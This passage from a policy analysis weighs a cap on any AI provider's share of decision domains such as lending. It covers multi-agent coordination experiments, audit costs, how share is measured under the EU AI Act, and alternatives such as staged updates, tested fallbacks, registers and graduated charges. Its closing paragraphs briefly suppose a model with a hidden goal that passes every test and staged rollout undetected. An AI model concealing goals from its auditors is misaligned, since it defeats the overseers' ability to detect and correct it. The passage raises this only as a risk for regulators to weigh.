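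Paliskara and colleagues tested five models, but every agent in a team used the same model. Their results are therefore about having separate agents, not about using models from different companies. People could have separate agents even if one provider served everyone, so most of this coordination problem would exist without a cap.

A cap does additional harm where it prevents a provider from coordinating a whole domain. If several hospitals share a limited number of intensive care beds, one system that receives every request could allocate the beds better than four systems that each receive a quarter of the requests. A cap would do much less harm in loan approvals, where applicants rarely compete for the same specific thing.

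Better rules closed much of the gap. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day and act on whatever they heard, the success rate with Claude Opus 5 rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. In the group bookings, a platform rule that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages recovered 73 per cent of failed attempts, compared with 46 per cent when the agents just tried again. A regulator could require every company's agents to follow rules like these, but the fixes differed between settings, so someone would first have to find the right ones for each.

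#### When identical agents get in each other's way

Agents that think alike can also coordinate badly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one last chance to send a job to one of two servers. The larger server could handle six jobs and the smaller one two, so the group could complete at most eight. All nine learned that the larger server had just recovered from a failure, but they could not see each other's choices.

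With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose the larger server, so the smaller one stood idle and the agents completed about six jobs. Agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake. They sent about two thirds of their jobs to the smaller server and completed 4.9 on average.

Ezaki and colleagues didn't mix the models, but their results can be used to estimate how a mixed group would perform. If two of the nine agents ran on Gemini and the other seven on the remaining four models, the group would complete about 7.4 jobs on average, more than a group running on any one of the five models. No model would run more than two of the nine agents, so the group would also comply with a 30 per cent cap.

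That benefit depends on the models having different habits, and a mix of the other four would still have crowded onto one server. A single provider can also create variety by giving each agent a different random number. Without any instruction on how to use the number, groups running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25, and Gemini groups also improved to 7.25. Results for two other models hardly changed.

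### Checking and correcting four systems instead of one

A cap also gives auditors more work. Vipra and Korinek report the argument that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. Under a 30 per cent cap, a regulator has to examine at least four systems thoroughly, because each may handle a large part of the domain.

A cap without a larger budget for audits could replace one well-tested system with several poorly tested ones. Suppose 40 auditors working on one model have an 80 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw. If they split into four groups of ten, each with its own model, each group's chance is only about 33 per cent, assuming that every ten auditors add an equal and independent chance of success. If all the models are equally likely to be flawed, the expected share of decisions exposed to an undetected flaw more than triples. The regulator would need 160 auditors to return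 it to its original level.

Auditors may also need to test how the systems behave together. Five models form ten pairs, compared with six for four models, and an update to one of the five could require new tests with each of the other four. Such tests are already slow and expensive. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios one after another, once with every arrangement of agents, takes about 370 hours, and Paliskara and colleagues say most researchers can't yet afford such experiments.

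A cap also makes flaws more work to correct. If everyone uses one model, its developer can fix a flaw for the whole domain with one update. If four companies' models have the same flaw, each company has to develop and test its own correction, and an attacker may learn from the first company's fix how to exploit the other three. However, a mistake in a single update for everyone would also reach the whole domain. With several suppliers, a regulator could have one release its correction first and watch for problems before the others follow, provided the flaw is not urgent.

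## How a cap on AI share could be measured and enforced, and what could replace it

A regulator can't enforce a share cap without deciding what to count, and different counts can single out different companies. Suppose a country has 100 lenders, which receive a million applications a year for loans worth £10 billion. Each lender uses AI from one of four providers, with these shares:

| Provider | Lenders served | Calls to the model | Loan decisions | Value of the loans |
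|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 16% | 20% | 12% |
| B | 10% | 16% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| D | 25% | 48% | 15% | 18% |

Each provider exceeds a 30 per cent cap on exactly one measure. A sells to many small credit unions. B handles many small loans, and C handles fewer but larger ones. D's software calls its model eight times for each application, compared with once or twice for the others.

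The number of calls to the model is the easiest measure to manipulate. D could cut its share from 48 to about 10 per cent by combining its eight questions into one call, without changing any loan decisions. C's share would then rise from 20 to 34 per cent, even though C had changed nothing.

Counting lenders makes sense if the danger is a leak of their data, but it treats a village credit union like a national bank. Counting decisions is suited to measuring the risk of outages and bias, which affect applicants one by one. Weighting decisions by value is reasonable if bad large loans could bring down a bank, but it would count a mistake about a £500 loan as a hundredth of a mistake about a £50,000 loan, although the smaller loan may matter more to its borrower. A regulator could also cap two measures at once, as Britain did with Huawei's base stations and traffic.

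The regulator also has to define what counts as an AI decision. If it counted only fully automated approvals, a lender could avoid the cap by having an employee click "accept" after every AI recommendation. Counting every case in which the employee saw the AI's recommendation before deciding would prevent this.

### Which products count as one supplier

Several companies may sell access to the same model. For example, Amazon's cloud service offers Anthropic's Claude. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggest adding up a model's users across every company that offers it. This count suits concerns about bias, because a model makes much the same mistakes whoever sells it.

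The risk of outages depends partly on whose servers run the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines open-weight models and treats heavy use of a model with few hosts as a concentration risk. A model can also have a fair number of hosts but little traffic, as QwQ-32B did. A regulator therefore has to measure how much traffic each host handles.

The EU already has a rule of thumb for fine-tuned versions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Later versions by the original provider count as the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If a share cap used these rules, almost every fine-tuned version would count toward the original developer's share.

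Computing power is a poor guide to behaviour, though. Fine-tuning that uses little computing power can change which applicants a model rejects. A company that trained a new model from scratch on the answers of a competitor's model would count as a separate supplier, even if its model had picked up the same mistakes.

A regulator could instead compare the models' behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The first is to score each model on several broad abilities and add up the differences. The second is to give both models the same questions and apply Goel and colleagues' similarity formula to their answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues lean toward the first because general-purpose models do many different tasks.

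The second method would suit a share cap better. Suppose two lending models each decide 900 of 1,000 test applications correctly, but make their mistakes on different people. Their ability scores could be identical, so the first method might group them as one. But both are right on only 800 applications and they are never both wrong, so they agree on 80 per cent. Equally accurate independent models would agree on 82 per cent, so the pair's similarity under the second method is about −0.1. Anyone whom one model wrongly rejects would get a correct decision from the other.

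Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that no objective line separates a modified model from a new one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers. The EU's rules give a company a reason to keep its modifications small, because a new model brings extra duties, but under a share cap the company would want its product to count as new. It might train the model to answer the regulator's test questions differently while leaving the shared flaws in place, so the regulator would have to keep the questions secret and change them often.

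#### Clouds and chips

Counting models does not measure how much equipment they share. If four providers each serve a quarter of a domain but three rent servers from the same cloud company, an outage at that company could stop 75 per cent of the domain's decisions. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the top three cloud providers served more than 80 per cent of respondents from the financial industry.

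*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from Vanderbilt University, describes how closely the AI industry's layers are connected. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out servers and offer AI models, and all three have invested in Anthropic. A regulator could cap each layer separately, but a cap on clouds would need several large cloud companies with room to grow. A cap on chips is less urgent because installed chips keep working if their maker stops deliveries, though a flaw in the software that controls them could still affect several clouds at once.

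### Provider shares in 2026

No official body appears to publish current provider shares for a decision domain such as lending or hiring. The available figures come mostly from market researchers, pollsters and payment companies, and they measure different things:

- Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* estimates revenue and monthly users worldwide.
- Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* counts which of more than 70,000 American businesses pay each provider, using data from Ramp's expense management service.
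- Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults in March which AI services they had used in the past week.
- CodeSOTA (2026), a small data site, tracks tokens, the fragments of text that models process, on OpenRouter. Developers use that service to reach many companies' models through one account.

| Measure | Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | Counterpoint Research | 31% | 29% | 12% |
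| Monthly users, first quarter | Counterpoint Research | 2% | 22% | 18% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, April | CodeSOTA | 12% | – | 13% |
| US businesses that pay | Ramp | 41% | 39.5% | – |
| US adults who use its chatbot weekly, March | Ipsos | 3% | 31% | 21% |
| Financial firms that use its models | Cambridge Judge Business School | 35% | 76% | 57% |

Only the first three rows divide up a total. The others can add up to more than 100 per cent because many customers use several providers. In February, 16 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kharazian (2026), the company's lead economist. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 82.4 per cent of 170 active users had two or more.

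A 30 per cent cap on worldwide revenue would have restricted Anthropic in early 2026, but a cap on users would have restricted nobody. The revenue figures are also unreliable. Counterpoint Research gives Anthropic's monthly revenue per user as $16.2 in one place and $33.3 in another, and only the second is consistent with Counterpoint's other figures.

Accounting rules also affect a company's measured share of revenue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, and cite an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole industry. These figures give Anthropic 37 per cent and OpenAI 23 per cent. But when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own cut, so the same sale adds more to Anthropic's share than it would to OpenAI's.

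Changing how an AI system's share is measured can shift the figure more than a year of competition might. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported Ramp's April figures as 34.4 per cent for Anthropic and 32.3 per cent for OpenAI. After Ramp revised its method, OpenAI stood at 39.5 per cent. Ramp called its latest month "essentially flat", so the revision probably explains much of that seven-point increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* also points out that Ramp counts only who pays, not how much they use or spend.

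Polls have similar problems. The March poll found that 21 per cent of American adults used Google's Gemini weekly. A May poll by another company, reported in PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly*, found 38 per cent. Some of the difference was growth, but the second company had already found 25 per cent in February.

Shares measured in tokens and in money differ the most. Chinese developers' models handled 52 per cent of the tokens that CodeSOTA tracked in April, but China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Large companies often buy directly from a developer, so OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Cheap models also process a lot of text for little money.

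### The EU's test of 10,000 business users

The EU's AI Act already contains a measure of deployment. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can add other models to the group.

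One criterion for adding a model is its reach. Annex XIII of the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the Act sets no threshold for it. A model that meets the reach criterion can keep growing, because the Act doesn't limit its share.

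The threshold is fixed at 10,000 business users, so a small domain could depend entirely on one model that never reaches it. The EU has only about 5,000 banks, so one model could decide every bank loan there and stay below the threshold. But a popular writing assistant could pass it with a tiny share of office work.

Röttger and colleagues propose a more precise measure. Each company that offers a model would report how many people sent the model more than a set number of requests each month. They reject surveys because people often don't know which version of a model they used, and download counts because they are a poor measure of use. A company that buys access to a model for its own app might look like one user while serving millions of people, so it would also report its users.

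Their measure deliberately leaves out people who are only affected by a model's decisions. If 200 bank employees use a model to reject 100,000 applicants, the model is counted as having 200 users. That fits their main concern, which is biased chatbots gradually shaping what people believe, but a share cap on lending would have to count the 100,000 applicants.

The reporting system they describe could still be adapted. Each month, lenders would report how many decisions they made with each model, and the regulator would check the totals against the providers' records. Small lenders could be exempt. Röttger and colleagues recommend collecting reports for several months before setting any threshold, because nobody yet knows how many users each model has.

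#### A provider can't calculate its own share

A provider knows how many decisions its own models make, but not how many its competitors' models make. It could also exceed the cap without gaining a customer. For example, a provider with 28 per cent of the AI decisions in a domain would rise to 31 per cent if a competitor with 10 per cent closed and its customers went back to making decisions by hand. The regulator would therefore have to publish totals regularly and give companies time to adjust. Measuring share against all decisions, including those made by people, would avoid the second problem.

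Shares can also change faster than a regulator acts. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures on business spending on language models from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. In these figures, OpenAI's share fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. A 30 per cent cap would have restricted OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2025. If a regulator had opened a case against OpenAI in 2023, the company's share could have fallen below the cap before the case ended.

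### Alternatives to a cap

#### Faulty updates: release them in stages

Staged updates would limit the damage from a crash like the one CrowdStrike caused more than a cap would. Suppose one provider serves a whole domain and sends each update to 1 per cent of its customers on the first day, 10 per cent on the second and everyone on the third. A fault that stops the software within minutes would affect 1 per cent of the domain. A provider that stayed within a 30 per cent cap but updated all its customers at once would expose up to 30 per cent.

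A new bias might take months to notice, so it would pass all three stages. A regulator could require the provider to keep a tenth of decisions on the previous version for a year, so auditors could compare how the two versions treat similar applicants. The comparison would not reveal a flaw that both versions share, and the provider would need to roll out security fixes faster.

#### Outages: test the backup on real work

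A fallback system can protect a domain when the main model fails or is withdrawn, while still allowing the best model to be used on ordinary days. The fallback has to work at short notice, which a contract alone doesn't ensure. To test this, a regulator could, for example, require each bank to run all its loan approvals on the fallback for one day every three months.

The backups also need enough capacity for all the customers who might switch to them at once. Suppose a provider with 60 per cent of a domain fails, and all its customers have chosen the same backup supplier, which normally handles 10 per cent. That supplier would then have seven times its usual work. It could fail under that load even if each bank had passed its own test on a different day. The regulator would therefore have to add up the capacity each backup supplier has promised and test several banks at once.

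Using several suppliers creates extra work. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes a company with four AI suppliers that has to review four sets of security arrangements, reconcile four kinds of bill and measure usage on four separate systems. Routing software, which chooses a model for each request, can save money by sending easy questions to cheap models. One such system, RouteLLM, cut costs by 85 per cent on one test and 45 per cent on another. Similar software could automatically keep a bank within a share cap, but every decision would then depend on the router.

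#### Cut-offs: make suppliers easier to leave

Ramzanali and Rajan want to protect companies that build products on another company's model. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to several Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some users left for competing tools, and OpenAI's purchase never went through.

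Under the proposed American rule, a company that sells access to its models could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers on access, price, speed or quality. It could still offer different tiers of service and refuse customers for security reasons, but it could not charge customers for switching or for using several companies' models. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer that Congress enact the rule, because they expect lawsuits if the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, imposes it.

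The rule would have protected Windsurf from losing its supplier for commercial reasons. It would not have helped in an outage, and it doesn't limit concentration. It might even increase concentration, since companies could rely on the leading model with less fear of losing access. But a neutrality rule would be useful alongside a share cap. A provider at its limit has to turn some customers away, and without the rule it could choose to refuse its competitors' customers or the least profitable ones.

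Ending switching charges would remove only some of the obstacles to changing providers. In Menlo's figures, 11 per cent of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from their existing provider. A bank that changes models has to test its software and prompts again, whatever its contract allows. The rule would therefore work best if the bank had already tested a fallback.

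#### Unknown dependence: require a register

A regulator can't tell that most hospitals in a region rely on one model unless the hospitals report it. Hospitals could list the model they use for each important kind of decision, along with its version, who hosts it and which cloud it runs on. The EU's DORA law already makes financial firms keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers.

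A register would help a regulator decide where to require backups and whether a cap is needed, though it would not prevent failures by itself. It would also be cheaper than a cap, which requires the same information. Attackers could use the details to find a widely used target, so the regulator might publish only totals.

#### Large shares: add duties or charges as a provider grows

A regulator could let a provider grow but add requirements as its share rises. At 10 per cent of a domain, the provider might have to report incidents. At 20 per cent it would also release updates in stages, and at 30 per cent it would pay for independent tests for bias and hidden goals. Banking regulation works in a similar way. The world's most systemically important banks must hold extra capital, and those whose failure would do the most damage must hold the most.

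Another possibility is a charge on each decision that rises with the provider's share. In Belgaid's formula, the wider harm from a model's common errors grows with the square of its share, so one more decision adds harm in proportion to the share. If two providers' models are equally accurate and their common errors are independent, sending a decision to the provider with 60 per cent of the domain adds twice as much wider harm as sending it to the one with 30 per cent, so the charge should be twice as high.

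Suppose the charge is 10p per loan application for a provider with a 10 per cent share and 60p for one with 60 per cent. A bank then pays 50p more per application to use the larger provider. If the larger provider's model prevents one more bad loan in every 100 applications, and each bad loan costs £200, it saves the bank £2 per application and the bank will stay. If the two models are almost equally good, the bank will probably move to the smaller provider. Unlike a cap, the charge never leaves a customer without a supplier, but it can't guarantee that any share stays below a dangerous level. The regulator would also have to estimate the size of the common errors to set the charge.

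Extra duties work best against problems that tests can find, such as a gap in approval rates between groups. If the tests miss a model's hidden goal, staged updates and backups would not help much either, because the model would pass every stage and nobody would know to switch to a backup. A cap would still limit how widely such a model is used.
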